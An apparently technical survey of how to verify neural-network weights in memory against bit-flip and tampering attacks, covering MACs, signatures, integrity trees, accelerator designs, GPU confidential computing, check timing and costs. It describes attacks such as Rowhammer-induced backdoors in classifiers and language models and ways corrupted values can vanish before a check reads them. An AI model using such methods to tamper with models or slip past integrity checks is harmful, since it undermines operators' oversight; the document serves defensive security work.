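An attacker can also target the check's own code. In one attack, altering a single branch instruction in NVIDIA's matrix library cut the accuracy of image classifiers from as much as 80% to 0% without changing any weights. ModelShield runs as a program on the GPU, so an attacker could presumably alter its comparison in the same way and make every check pass.

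They also gained root on the host computer, even with the IOMMU enabled. As with GPUThor, only checks that run outside the operating system's control remain useful.

### What a signature adds

A MAC suits a machine that checks its own memory, because the same party makes and verifies the tags. It works poorly for publishing a model, because anyone able to verify the download could also produce valid tags for altered weights.

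A digital signature separates the ability to sign from the ability to verify, and it also proves origin to outsiders. If a company finds a backdoor in a model it received, a valid signature is evidence that the publisher signed those weights. A MAC would not prove this to a court, because the company also holds the key and could have made the tag itself. NIST says the assurance from a MAC "is not transferable to third parties".

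Systems verify the publisher's signature once, when they load the model, and put the verified digest in trusted storage. Later checks hash the weights again and compare the result with that digest. Signature schemes generally sign a short digest of the file, so verifying the signature before every request would also mean hashing all of the weights, then doing a calculation with the public key. That calculation adds nothing after the first time, because neither the signature nor the digest it covers has changed.

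Comparing digests is also stricter than verifying a signature. A valid signature shows that the publisher signed these weights at some point, so an attacker who can write to memory could substitute an older or weaker model along with its genuine signature. The stored digest matches only the model that the operator loaded.

With one digest for a whole model, the system must read every weight before it can trust any of them. Checking small blocks separately avoids this but needs a reference value for each block, and a large model has far too many of these to fit in on-chip memory. After verifying the signature, a chip can compute a MAC for each block with a key that never leaves the chip and store the tags in ordinary memory.

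## How can an accelerator verify weights as it reads them from memory?

An accelerator, a chip specialised for neural-network arithmetic, can use its own secret key to compute a MAC for each block of data it writes to memory outside the chip, and store the MAC beside the block. Whenever it reads the block back, it recomputes the MAC and raises an alarm if the result differs from the stored one. The check happens between memory and the arithmetic units, without involving the operating system.

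These designs assume a much stronger attacker than RADAR or HASHTAG does. *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) treats everything outside the accelerator as untrusted. The attacker may control all the software on the host computer and may also have physical access to the memory chips.

### What goes into each MAC

tag = MAC(key; data, address, version number)

Including the data in the tag's computation catches changed bits. Including the address stops an attacker from copying a valid block and its tag over a different block. The version number changes with every write to that address, which prevents replay, where an attacker saves an old block with its tag and later puts both back.

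In the earlier MAC example, the weights 12, −7, 30 and 5 had the polynomial value 232, and adding a mask of 100 gave the tag 75 modulo 257. The mask depends on the address and version number. Suppose the operator loads a new model, and the mask for the new version at the same address is 41. If an attacker puts back the old weights and tag, the chip computes 232 + 41, which is 16 modulo 257 and doesn't match the old tag of 75.

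Most of these designs also encrypt the memory, but encryption alone doesn't detect changes. The usual method, counter mode, XORs the data with a pad of random-looking bits. If the pad for a weight of 12 (00001100) is 10110010, memory holds 10111110. An attacker who flips the top bit leaves 00111110, which the chip decrypts to 10001100, or −116. The attacker can therefore flip the weight's sign bit without knowing the pad.

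### Why general processors need a tree

To check a MAC, the chip must know the right version number. A general-purpose processor runs programs that write to any address in any order, so every 64-byte block needs its own number. Intel's SGX, a protected mode for processors, originally used 56 bits per block. That adds 11% to storage, far too much to keep on the chip. But if the numbers are stored in ordinary memory, an attacker can put back the old data, tag and version number together, and the check will pass.

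The standard method is a tree of version numbers. Eight version numbers share a memory block with their own MAC, which depends on another version number one level up. Those higher numbers are also stored in blocks of eight, and so on until the top level, the root, fits on the chip. Each write raises every version number along the path to the root. If an attacker restores an old version number, the MAC check fails because the number above it is newer, and the attacker can't change the root because it is on the chip.

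In the tree that Hua and colleagues simulated, four levels cover 128 megabytes and each additional level multiplies the coverage by eight, so 8 gigabytes needs six levels. To verify one block, the chip may have to fetch its tag, its version number and several levels of the tree. A small on-chip cache avoids many of these reads.

### One version number for all the weights

The chip writes all the weights once, when it loads the model, and only reads them during inference, so a single version number covers them all. The design in *MgX*, later called MGX, keeps this number in an on-chip register and raises it by one whenever a new model is loaded. Because no version numbers are stored in memory, the chip doesn't need an integrity tree to protect them. Blocks can safely share a version number because each block's MAC also depends on its address. Each new session uses fresh keys, so an attacker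 can't reuse blocks saved from an earlier one.

Intermediate results take slightly more work because the chip overwrites them for every input. MGX builds their version numbers from the number of inputs so far and the layer number, both of which the chip already has.

*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) treats weights the same way, but it lets the untrusted host supply the version number the chip should expect when reading intermediate results. A dishonest host could supply an old number and put back old results. With integrity protection on, the chip hashes every instruction and its operands and signs the hash, so the user could detect this afterwards. Weights aren't exposed to this attack because the chip always controls their version number.

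### How large should a block be?

The MACs themselves still take up memory and bandwidth. The table shows the overhead of 8-byte MACs for a hypothetical model with 16 gigabytes of weights in 40 equal layers.

| One MAC for every | Extra memory | MACs for the whole model | Read before the chip can trust any of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 12.5% | 2 GB | 64 bytes |
| 512 bytes | 1.6% | 250 MB | 512 bytes |
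| 1 kilobyte | 0.8% | 125 MB | 1 kilobyte |
| Layer | almost none | 320 bytes | 400 MB |
| Model | almost none | 8 bytes | 16 GB |

A chip has to read a whole block to verify any part of it, so if it needs 64 bytes out of a 512-byte block, it must fetch and process all 512. This happens often, because chips work through a layer in tiles, pieces small enough for on-chip memory, and the tiles can overlap or cut across blocks. Shrivastava and Sarangi, in *Securator*, object to GuardNN's 512-byte blocks for this reason. A layer would have to read its input in the order the previous layer wrote it, and they found this impractical for modern image networks, which change the order from layer to layer.

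Their objection mostly concerns intermediate results. A weight normally belongs to one layer, so the loader can store the weights in the order that layer will read them.

When tiles overlap, Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, set the block size to the largest length that divides both the overlap and the rest of each tile. If two tiles are 12 and 8 units long and overlap by 4, the remaining lengths are 8 and 4, so blocks of 4 units fit everywhere and the chip never fetches a block it only partly needs.

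### Combining block MACs into one

Securator computes a value for every 64-byte block but doesn't store a MAC for each one. It XORs the values into a running total and compares totals after reading the whole layer. XOR gives the same result in any order, so the chip can read the blocks in any order.

XOR gives the same result in any order, so MACs of 5, 3 and 4 combine to 2 however they are arranged. If each MAC covers only the data, an attacker can therefore shuffle the blocks of a layer and still pass the check, as Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SeDA*. They prevent this by including each block's position in its MAC. Securator's formula already contains the layer number and the block's index, so it also detects shuffling.

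Any value XORed with itself gives zero, so a block that the chip reads twice drops out of the XOR total, whether or not someone has tampered with it. Securator therefore keeps a separate total for first reads. It expects the total over all reads to be zero after an even number of reads, and to equal the first-read total after an odd number. But if the chip reads a tile of weights three times and a bit flips after the first read, the two wrong values cancel and the check passes. Checking each pass over the weights separately would detect the change.

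A layer MAC also requires the chip to read the entire layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, where most experts are idle at any moment, each expert would need its own MAC.

SeDA XORs block MACs into layer MACs, which are few enough to keep on the chip, and can cover all the weights with a single model MAC. The chip can check the model MAC only at the end of inference, so it would have to hold back its output until then.

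### What the designs cost

Nearly all the published figures come from simulations. In the 2020 preprint, Hua and colleagues simulated MGX on an open-source accelerator running four image classifiers, LeNet, AlexNet, GoogleNet and ResNet-50. The introduction gives the overhead of general-purpose protection as 20 to 30%, but the measured averages were 15% for inference and 24% for training. The overhead of MGX was less than 1%. It increased memory traffic during inference by 0.8%, as expected with an 8-byte MAC per kilobyte.

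In the later version, *MGX*, Hua, Umar and colleagues (2022) report a less favorable result, with average overhead falling from 28% to 4% over a wider range of neural networks. That is still a large reduction, but 4% is the better figure to remember.

GuardNN's prototype on a reprogrammable chip slowed four image classifiers by at most 3.1%, but it only encrypts and does not check integrity. The integrity figures come from a simulation of a chip like Google's first TPU. Hua and colleagues give the average slowdown for inference as 1.05%, but their comparison table lists a factor of 1.05 for the VGG network, which they describe as 5%, so the average is probably about 5% too.

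Shrivastava and Sarangi simulated GuardNN as 64 to 75% slower than an unprotected chip, but they gave it 64-byte blocks and no cache for MACs, whereas its designers recommend 512-byte blocks. In their simulations, Securator was about 20% faster than TNPU, the best competing design. They also built a proof of concept on a reprogrammable chip, but it has no way to raise an alarm.

In 2025, Xuan and colleagues compared several schemes in simulation on 13 networks and two chips. The server chip was modelled on Google's first TPU and the phone chip on a Samsung processor. The 2026 paper adds energy figures for the server chip.

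| Scheme | Slowdown, server chip | Slowdown, phone chip | Extra memory energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX-style tree, 64-byte blocks | 22.0% | 21.1% | 30.8% |
| SGX-style tree, 512-byte blocks | 8.5% | 5.8% | 21.9% |
| MGX-style, 64-byte blocks | 10.9% | 11.0% | 13.8% |
| MGX-style, 512-byte blocks | 4.3% | 2.9% | 8.9% |
| SeDA and the 2026 design | under 1% | practically none | under 1.6% |

Removing the tree halves the slowdown, and larger blocks more than halve it again. The two papers report the same slowdowns for the older schemes to two decimal places, so the 2026 paper does not independently confirm the 2025 one.

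The simulated server chip reads memory at 20 gigabytes per second, whereas NVIDIA's H100 reads about three terabytes per second. The proportion of extra traffic should be the same on a faster chip, but that chip would need enough cryptographic hardware to keep up. Hua and colleagues estimated that 344 small encryption engines could keep up with the first TPU's memory bandwidth of 34 gigabytes per second, adding 0.3% to the chip's area and 1.8% to its power use. An H100 would need roughly a hundred times as many engines, though it is also a much larger chip.

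### What GPUs on sale check

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have a confidential-computing mode meant to protect a customer's data even from whoever runs the machine. It works only with a confidential virtual machine, which the CPU isolates from the rest of the host (*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, 2025).

According to NVIDIA's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the virtual machine encrypts data bound for the GPU and places it in a shared area of main memory called the bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data into its own memory, decrypts it and starts work. The transfers use AES-GCM, an encryption method with a built-in MAC, so a change in transit raises an error, according to Edgeless Systems, a confidential-computing company. After the transfer, the company writes, "everything runs in plaintext inside the GPU".

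The H100 protects weights in its memory through access control. According to the slides *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, the GPU blocks traffic into and out of a protected region of its memory. This stops a hostile host from overwriting the weights, but it can't detect a bit that has flipped inside the region. The H100 relies on its ECC memory alone to detect such flips. Confidential computing mode does make Rowhammer harder to attempt, because each GPU serves a single virtual machine and an attacker would have to run code inside it.

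In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA (2025) describes encrypted transfers between processor and GPU for the H100 and the newer B200. It also mentions encrypting traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips, but only for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. The notes describe no integrity check of GPU memory for any of these products. Encrypting memory hides the weights from someone probing the circuit board, but a flipped bit would still decrypt to a wrong weight without triggering an error. With some encryption methods, the flip would scramble sixteen bytes at once, making it harder for an attacker to control the resulting values.

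On its *Confidential AI Solutions* page, NVIDIA promises confidentiality and integrity for models on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. The H100, a Hopper GPU, protects integrity by verifying transfers and blocking access, rather than by checking a MAC at every read.

Intel made a similar choice for processors. As Shrivastava and Sarangi recount, the original SGX had the full tree but could protect only 128 to 256 megabytes. Intel dropped hardware integrity and replay protection in the server version so that it could cover up to 512 gigabytes. A tree that tracks every write would have added too much overhead at that scale, but weights don't need one.

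Until a GPU maker adds MACs for read-only data, an operator who wants to verify the weights in an H100's memory during inference has to do it in software, inside the protected environment.

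## When should the check run, and what can happen between check and use?

A chip that verifies a MAC on every read checks the same bytes it is about to use. A software check reads the weights at one moment and the model reads them at another, and a bit can flip in between. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. How much damage it allows depends on where the check falls in the course of an inference:

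1. **Load.** The server copies the weights from the file into memory.
2. **Fetch.** The processor copies the weights of a layer from memory into its on-chip cache.
3. **Compute.** The processor multiplies and adds. A language model repeats the fetching and computing for every token, or word fragment, so an answer of 200 tokens means reading the weights about 200 times.
4. **Release.** The server sends the answer to the user, or to a program that acts on it.

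Suppose a bit flips in a model's weights just after the model generates the 80th token of a 200-token answer. A check before the answer finds nothing, although the last 120 tokens come from a damaged model. A check at the end finds the flip, and the server can discard the answer if it hasn't sent it yet. Chat services usually show text as the model generates it, so by then the user may have read most of the damaged part.

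The table compares the possible schedules, assuming that the check covers all the weights and that no match is accidental.

| When the check runs | Flips it catches | Bad output that may already be out |
|---|---|---|
| Once, before the first inference | Those already present | Everything after a later flip |
| At fixed intervals | Those still present at the next check | Everything since the flip |
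| On each block as the chip fetches it | Those in the block at that moment | None, if the chip computes on the copy it checked |
| Once per prompt, alongside the answer | Those present during the check | Tokens from flips after the check |
| After each answer, before release | Those still present when the check reads them | None, if the server holds the answer back |

### Checking once

In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) attacked a computer whose processor and built-in graphics unit share one memory. The processor loads the weights, and the graphics unit reads them in place. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same machine and pauses the model server twice. During the first pause, the program fills memory until the operating system drops the targeted parts of the model, then has them read back from the file onto weak memory cells. During the second, just before the first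 inference, it hammers those cells.

The flips plant a backdoor. Six versions of three image classifiers put pictures with the attacker's pattern in the attacker's chosen category 88.9% of the time, while their average accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 92.4% to 86.3%.

As a defence, Wang and colleagues computed a SHA-256 digest of the weights immediately before the first inference and compared it with one made in advance. If the two differ, the server refuses to run the model. The check took between 2 and 206 milliseconds, depending on the model, and it detects corruption already in memory.

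The server never repeats the check, so the same attack would probably succeed if the attacker waited. Moving the weights onto weak cells doesn't change them, so the digest would still match, and the attacker could hammer at any time after the check. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, and they claim only to detect persistent corruption from the attack they evaluated. A check at deployment is still useful because it also catches a damaged file or a faulty copy.

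### Checking each block as it arrives

RADAR checks weights as they are fetched, which would leave almost no gap between check and use if interleaving did not spread each group across memory. With 512 weights per group and a spacing of about 512, a group in a large layer spans some 262,000 weights, or 256 kilobytes. The processor that Li and colleagues simulated has a 64-kilobyte second-level cache, so by the time it has read the last weight of a group, it has probably dropped the first. It must therefore either fetch that weight again after the check or use it before the check is complete.

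The resulting gap is short. ResNet-18 takes about 3.3 seconds per image on that slow processor, or roughly 0.16 seconds per layer. A flip during the gap could spoil one inference, but the check would normally detect it during the next one.

Hardware designs face the same problem when a MAC covers a large block. The chip can wait until it has verified the whole block, or it can start computing and keep the results on the chip until the verification finishes. Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SILK*, combine the two approaches for language models with low-precision weights:

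- They divide the weights into units of 256 bytes, and hide a 36-bit keyed check in the lowest bits of each unit's weights.
- In the fastest setting, a unit may enter the computation once its own check and the next unit's check have passed.
- Results may leave the chip only after a 128-bit tag covering 32 units has also matched.

By their analysis, a forger has about a 2^−30 chance of getting altered weights into the computation before 64 failed attempts lock the key, and about a 2^−122 chance of getting a result off the chip. In tests of the simulated circuit, none of the tampered units led to any output.

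Computing before the check is safe only if the unverified data can't affect anything outside the chip. This mostly holds for weights, but not for a lookup table that determines which address the chip reads next, because the read request leaves the chip. Qi and colleagues therefore verify such tables before the chip uses them.

An alarm also has to stop an attack before it does harm. GPUThor took over its host in the 10 milliseconds that programs keep running after a double memory error. Lin and colleagues found that the host can't issue new commands to the card in that time, so a wrong answer from a model would probably never get out. But an attacker's program that is already running can continue without new commands.

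### Why the check can come last

ModelShield checks only after the inference. That may look like the wrong order, but it has an advantage over checking first.

If a flipped bit stays flipped until the check reads it, a matching hash at the end of an inference means that the weights were correct throughout. A check before the inference can't show this, because a bit can flip a moment later. Checking last does cause an occasional false rejection, in which a bit flips after the computation but before the hash and the server discards a good answer.

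Whether the check runs before or after inference matters more when several users take turns on one GPU. The GPUHammer paper reports that common scheduling software gives each user 250 milliseconds at a time, enough to hammer a row repeatedly. In ModelShield's tests, an inference took about 20 milliseconds and the fastest hash less than half a millisecond, so both can fit into one turn. A language model that writes for several seconds needs many turns, and an attacker can hammer between them. Checking after the answer, rather than before it, would catch the resulting bit flips.

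*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), a detector for language models, also checks after processing each prompt and before delivering the response. It feeds the model a fixed test input and compares the result with a stored one instead of hashing the weights. Operators can also run the test in the same batch as the user's prompt, which saves time but weakens the protection. The test produces one token, which takes one pass through the weights, while a 200-token answer takes about 200. If a bit flips during the rest of the answer, it can't be detected until the next prompt's test.

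A server that withholds an answer after a failed check may still keep other results computed from the bad weights. Servers often store the KV cache for text that many prompts share, such as a long set of instructions, and reuse it for other users. Neither *BridgeHammer*'s digest nor ModelShield's would cover this cache. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each cached block when the server finishes computing it and again at every reuse. This catches later flips in the block, but if the weights were already damaged, the digest matches values that were wrong from the start. After an alarm, the server should therefore also delete every block it has computed since the last successful check.

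### When the evidence disappears

The argument for checking after inference fails if the weights are wrong during inference and correct again when the check reads them. Guo and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a flipped cell can't flip back, but newer measurements on processor memory have put that assumption in doubt.

Even if an attacker could reverse a flip, the timing would be hard, though probably not impossible. Lin and colleagues needed at least 12,300 activations of a row to flip a bit on an RTX A6000, and a memory bank needs about 45 nanoseconds between activations, so a flip takes at least 0.55 milliseconds of uninterrupted hammering. The attacker has to reverse the flip after the model last uses the weight and before the hash reads it, which leaves almost no time for the final layer. The first layer's weights are unused for most of the inference, which takes about 20 milliseconds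 in ModelShield's tests, but the attacker would have to hammer while the model is running.

Wrong values can also disappear without any such precision:

- **Faults in a cache.** A bit may flip in the on-chip copy of a weight while the copy in main memory stays correct. The processor computes with the bad copy and later drops it, and the hash then reads the good one. Tahmasivand and colleagues use the same effect in repair. After an alarm, they clear the cache and run the test again, and if the mismatch has gone, they treat the fault as fixed.
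- **Faults in transit.** Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *FATCAT*, used electromagnetic pulses to change language models' answers during inference "while the stored weights stay intact", so a later check of memory would pass.
- **Reloading.** If the server restarts or reloads a model between the answer and the check, it replaces the damaged weights with clean ones. In *BridgeHammer*, an ordinary program could force parts of the model out of memory, after which the system read them again from the file. An attacker might use this to remove the evidence of an earlier flip. Wang and colleagues did it only before the graphics unit had started using the weights, and the system may keep them in place afterwards.
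- **Direct writes.** An attacker who can write to GPU memory, as in GPUBreach, can simply put the old weights back before the check.

Adding a check at the start doesn't help, because the weights are clean at both the start and the end. Checking each block as it arrives would catch data corrupted in main memory or on the way from it, but would still miss a fault in the cache after the check. RADAR and SILK assume that on-chip memory is safe, so they don't cover that case either.

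Checking last works well against Rowhammer flips in main memory because they usually stay until something rewrites them. It can miss brief faults, so an operator who expects those needs to verify the computation as well as the weights.

### Checking a few layers at a time

Hashing two random layers of ResNet-20 per request was one example of a partial check. In general, if a system checks a random fraction q of the layers in each round, a lasting change to one layer survives t rounds with probability

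(1 − q)^t

If each round checks 4 of 32 layers, q is 1/8. The probability that the change goes undetected is 87.5% after one round, 26% after ten, and about 0.9% after 35.

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is designed to stop people from running unauthorised models on phones and similar devices. Every 100 tokens by default, a protected part of the device picks a few layers at random, copies them in and tests them. The device resets if any layer fails.

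Their estimate of the risk is much more favourable than the calculation above. For the Llama 3 model with 32 layers, they give an attacker a 0.35% chance of surviving ten rounds. But this assumes that the attacker has changed four layers. If m of L layers have changed and the system checks k of them, the chance of surviving one round is

C(L − m, k) / C(L, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For four changed layers this is 20,475/35,960, or 57%, and the tenth power is about 0.36%. Replacing a model means changing many layers, so the assumption suits their purpose. A bit-flip attack may need only one.

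The table applies the formula to a single changed layer, using AttestLLM's settings for each model.

| Model | Layers checked per round | Chance of surviving 10 rounds | Rounds until the chance is below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 2 of 16 | 26% | 35 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 2 of 28 | 48% | 63 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 4 of 32 | 26% | 35 |
| Qwen3, 4 and 8 billion | 4 of 36 | 31% | 40 |
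| Phi-4, 15 billion | 6 of 40 | 20% | 29 |

At 100 tokens per round, 35 rounds are 3,500 tokens, or several pages of text. The 8-billion-parameter Llama would generate about 750 tokens on average between the flip and the check that detects it.

Even these figures are too optimistic for bit flips. AttestLLM checks for a watermark, a hidden pattern of about 20 bits that Zhang and colleagues train into each layer's output. A single flip might leave all 20 bits intact, in which case the layer would pass every time the system selected it. Zhang and colleagues tested replaced and retrained layers, but not individual flips. If the system hashed each selected layer instead, the formula would hold almost exactly.

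Random selection is also inefficient against lasting changes. Checking the 32 layers in order, four at a time, covers them all in eight rounds, but an attacker who can undo changes would know when each layer is due. A compromise is to shuffle the layers, work through the list, and reshuffle. A lasting change then survives at most 15 rounds, which happens when a layer changes just after being checked at the start of one list and comes last in the next.

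None of these methods protects the first few answers. If the server checks an eighth of the layers before releasing each answer, the first answer from a model with one damaged layer has a seven in eight chance of being released. Partial checks limit how long an attack can last, which helps when the attacker needs the model to misbehave for hours but is little use when one bad answer is enough.

### How long can the interval be?

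Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that less frequent checks can still protect a model's answers because Rowhammer is slow. They cite GPUHammer, which they say took about 30 hours per memory bank to produce an effective bit flip.

Lin and colleagues spent the 30 hours sweeping a whole bank for weak cells, hammering each pattern for 128 milliseconds. An attacker has to find a weak cell only once, and can do so in their own memory before the victim has loaded a model. After that, the relevant time is a fraction of a second per attempt. In the same paper, 50 attempts to damage a model took about 30 minutes, and eight were usually enough. So even in 2025, an interval of several hours between checks would have given an attacker plenty of time.

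GPUThor has since removed most of the search time too, finding a usable bit flip in under a minute on all four GPUs it attacked. A check interval based on the speed of the fastest known attack needs revising whenever someone publishes a faster one.

It is safer to set the interval between checks by how much bad output the operator can tolerate. If a full check runs every five minutes, tampered weights may produce answers for up to five minutes plus the time the check takes. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), hashing a model of nearly a terabyte on an ordinary processor can take tens of minutes, which would make a five-minute interval impossible. An hour of exposure may be acceptable for a summariser of internal documents, since somebody can run the documents through again. A robot arm can't undo a movement, so its controller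 needs to finish the check before the arm moves.

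## What does checking cost, from small networks to billions of weights?

How often an operator can check a model depends on how long one check takes. Published times range from 0.02 milliseconds to tens of minutes because the models, hardware and kinds of check differ.

Every check takes time and storage, but storage is the smaller problem. No published design needs more than a few dozen kilobytes for an image classifier. Checking time grows with the number of weights, because a check of the whole model has to read all of them.

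### What the papers measured

Four groups timed a check on ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 weights. Li and colleagues simulated RADAR running on a chip with eight small Arm cores at 1 GHz. Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran HASHTAG on a Jetson TX2, an embedded NVIDIA board. Guo and colleagues ran ModelShield on a desktop graphics card, the GTX 1080 Ti, and Wang and colleagues ran the start-up check from *BridgeHammer* on an Intel i7-8700 processor. The table lists the ResNet-20 results first, then those for a larger model from each group. All the models have 8-bit weights and process one image at a time.

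| Check | Model | Hardware | Inference alone | Check | Added time | Reference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR, interleaved | ResNet-20 | Simulated Arm chip | 66.3 ms | 3.5 ms | 5.27% | 8.2 KB |
| CRC, same groups | ResNet-20 | Simulated Arm chip | 66.3 ms | 17.9 ms | 27% | 28.7 KB |
| HASHTAG, 2 layers | ResNet-20 | Jetson TX2 | 59.4 ms | 0.1 ms | 0.17% | 0.5 KB |
| ModelShield, SHA-256 | ResNet-20 | GTX 1080 Ti | 17.10 ms | 28.72 ms | 168% | 32 bytes per layer |
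| ModelShield, xxHash | ResNet-20 | GTX 1080 Ti | 17.10 ms | 0.92 ms | 5.4% | 8 bytes per layer |
| ModelShield, xxHash tree | ResNet-20 | GTX 1080 Ti | 17.10 ms | 0.02 ms | 0.12% | 8 bytes per layer |
| SHA-256 at start-up | ResNet-20 | Intel i7-8700 | not given | 2.42 ms | once | 32 bytes |
| RADAR, interleaved | ResNet-18 | Simulated Arm chip | 3,268 ms | 60 ms | 1.83% | 5.6 KB |
| CRC, same groups | ResNet-18 | Simulated Arm chip | 3,268 ms | 317 ms | 9.7% | 36.4 KB |
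| HASHTAG, 2 layers | ResNet-18 | Jetson TX2 | 198.5 ms | 0.7 ms | 0.35% | 0.5 KB |
| ModelShield, SHA-256 | VGG-11 | GTX 1080 Ti | 21.03 ms | 164.20 ms | 781% | 32 bytes per layer |
| ModelShield, xxHash | VGG-11 | GTX 1080 Ti | 21.03 ms | 22.12 ms | 105% | 8 bytes per layer |
| ModelShield, xxHash tree | VGG-11 | GTX 1080 Ti | 21.03 ms | 0.37 ms | 1.76% | 8 bytes per layer |
| SHA-256 at start-up | ResNet-50 | Intel i7-8700 | not given | 206 ms | once | 32 bytes |

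RADAR's abstract gives an overhead below 1% for ResNet-18, but that figure, 0.58%, is without interleaving. The overhead with interleaving is 1.83%, which is the fair figure because RADAR's reported detection rates depend on interleaving. Interleaving lengthens the check from 19 to 60 milliseconds, probably because weights that lie far apart in memory don't arrive in the cache together. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) makes a similar point about language models, where the overhead of a run-time check depends strongly on the hardware and on the order in which the check reads memory.

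The CRC takes about five times as long as RADAR's checksum on both networks. Shortening a check value saves storage but little time, because the time depends mostly on the work done per weight. Li and colleagues also timed a 10-bit CRC that protects only the sign bits. On ResNet-18 it took 315 milliseconds, compared with 317 for the 13-bit version, and cut the storage from 36.4 to 28.0 kilobytes.

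HASHTAG's checking time depends more on which layers it hashes than on how many. Hashing one layer of AlexNet took 1.3 milliseconds, while hashing five layers of MobileNetV2 took 0.1. Across the six networks, the check took between 0.1 and 1.8 milliseconds and needed at most 1.3 kilobytes.

The ModelShield paper mistakenly lists the tree version's overhead on MobileNetV2 as 0.10%. Adding 0.19 milliseconds to 19.51 is an overhead of 0.97%, about ten times higher. The claim that the tree version adds less than 2% overhead still holds.

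### Slow inference makes a check look cheap

Three of the papers also give ResNet-20's own running time per image: 17 milliseconds on the GTX 1080 Ti, 59 on the Jetson's GPU, 66 on the simulated chip and 662 on the Jetson's CPU. A check that takes 0.1 milliseconds would therefore add 0.6%, 0.17%, 0.15% or 0.015%, depending on which time it is compared with.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar report that HASHTAG runs 175 to 183 times faster than RADAR, but they compare each check's time as a share of inference time on different hardware. On ResNet-18, RADAR takes 60 milliseconds, or 1.83% of the 3.3 seconds that inference takes on the simulated chip. HASHTAG takes roughly 2 milliseconds, or 0.01% of the 20.9 seconds that inference takes on the Jetson's processor. HASHTAG is therefore about 30 times faster in absolute terms on ResNet-18, and about 18 times faster on ResNet-20 (0.2 against 3.5 milliseconds).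 Part of the remaining difference comes from the faster processor, and part from coverage, since HASHTAG hashed 7 of 21 layers in one network and 8 of 20 in the other.

The 17 milliseconds on the GTX 1080 Ti are also a slow baseline. The arithmetic for one such tiny image should take that card well under a millisecond, so most of the time probably goes into launching one layer after another. A server that processes images in batches uses the card much more efficiently. A batch takes longer than a single image, but one check covers the whole batch. Li and colleagues note the same effect for RADAR, because a processor can load each piece of the weights once and use it for many inputs.

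Checking speeds are easier to compare and scale up in bytes per second. RADAR with interleaving checks ResNet-18's 11.7 megabytes in 60 milliseconds, or about 195 megabytes per second, while the CRC checks 37 megabytes per second on the same simulated chip. Wang and colleagues' SHA-256 check took 111 milliseconds for 14.3 mebibytes of weights (about 135 megabytes per second) and 206 milliseconds for 24.3 mebibytes (about 124 megabytes per second).

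### Splitting a layer into √n chunks

ModelShield reports that a GPU took 164 milliseconds to hash VGG-11 with SHA-256. The GPU hashes the layers in parallel, but within a layer each step of the hash needs the result of the previous step, so one thread has to process the whole layer. A single GPU thread is slow. On VGG-11's largest layer, which has 2,359,296 weights, xxHash ran at about 107 megabytes per second, compared with the 19.4 gigabytes per second it reaches on one CPU core.

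Guo and colleagues fix this with a tree of two levels. They cut the layer into chunks, give each chunk its own thread, and then hash the chunk digests together into one final digest. Suppose the layer has n blocks, hashing n blocks into one takes (n − 1)·t, and there are c chunks. The total time is

L(c) = (n/c − 1)·t + (c − 1)·t

The first term is the time for one chunk, since all the chunks run at once, and the second is the time to combine the c digests. With few chunks the first term is large, and with many chunks the second is. Only n/c + c matters for finding the minimum. Its derivative, 1 − n/c², is zero when

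c = √n

and the total time is then 2(√n − 1)·t.

VGG-11's largest layer splits into 36,864 blocks of 64 bytes. The square root of 36,864 is 192, so the best arrangement is 192 chunks of 192 blocks. Processing the chunks in parallel takes 191 steps and combining their digests takes another 191. The total is 382 steps, compared with 36,863 if the blocks are processed one after another.

The formula counts every digest as a full block, but a SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes, or half a block. There is therefore half as much data to read at the second level, and the best number of chunks rises to √(2n), or about 272. That saves only about 6% compared with 192 chunks, so √n is a good enough rule.

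In the experiments, the tree made xxHash 60 times faster on VGG-11, 66 times faster on MobileNetV2 and about 46 times faster on ResNet-20. The formula predicts a speed-up of (√n + 1)/2, which should be about eight times larger for VGG-11 than for ResNet-20, whose largest layer is 64 times smaller, but the measured speed-ups differed much less. Something else must also affect the running time, perhaps starting the threads or reading all the weights from memory. The formula also assumes that the card has a free thread for every chunk.

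A tree digest differs from an ordinary hash of the same bytes, so the operator has to compute the reference value with the same chunks.

### Storage for eight billion weights

A language model with 8 billion 8-bit weights takes up 8 gigabytes. With RADAR's settings for ResNet-18, two bits for every 512 weights, the model would have 15.6 million groups and 3.9 megabytes of reference values. The table shows how these figures change with group size and check value length.

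| Weights per check value | Check value | Reference data |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 bits | 250 MB |
| 64 | 2 bits | 31 MB |
| 512 | 2 bits | 3.9 MB |
| 512 | 3 bits | 5.9 MB |
| 512 | 13-bit CRC | 25 MB |
| 8,192 | 8-byte tag | 7.8 MB |
| 8,192 | 32-byte SHA-256 digest | 31 MB |
| All | 32-byte SHA-256 digest | 32 bytes |

3.9 megabytes is small compared with 8 gigabytes, but it is 700 times what RADAR needs for ResNet-18, and all of it must be kept in trusted storage. GPU programs keep long-lived data in the card's main memory, which is the memory under attack. A hash tree avoids this problem because only its final digest needs protection, and the check can recompute everything below it. However, the system can then detect a change but not locate it, unless it also keeps the lower digests.

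Larger groups save storage but little time, because the check reads every weight whatever the group size. Li and colleagues use small groups so that repair erases fewer undamaged weights, since RADAR zeroes every weight in a flagged group.

### Reading eight gigabytes

The RTX A6000, the workstation card attacked in GPUHammer and GPUThor, can read 768 gigabytes per second from its memory. At about 700 gigabytes per second, reading 8 gigabytes takes 11 milliseconds, not counting the check's arithmetic.

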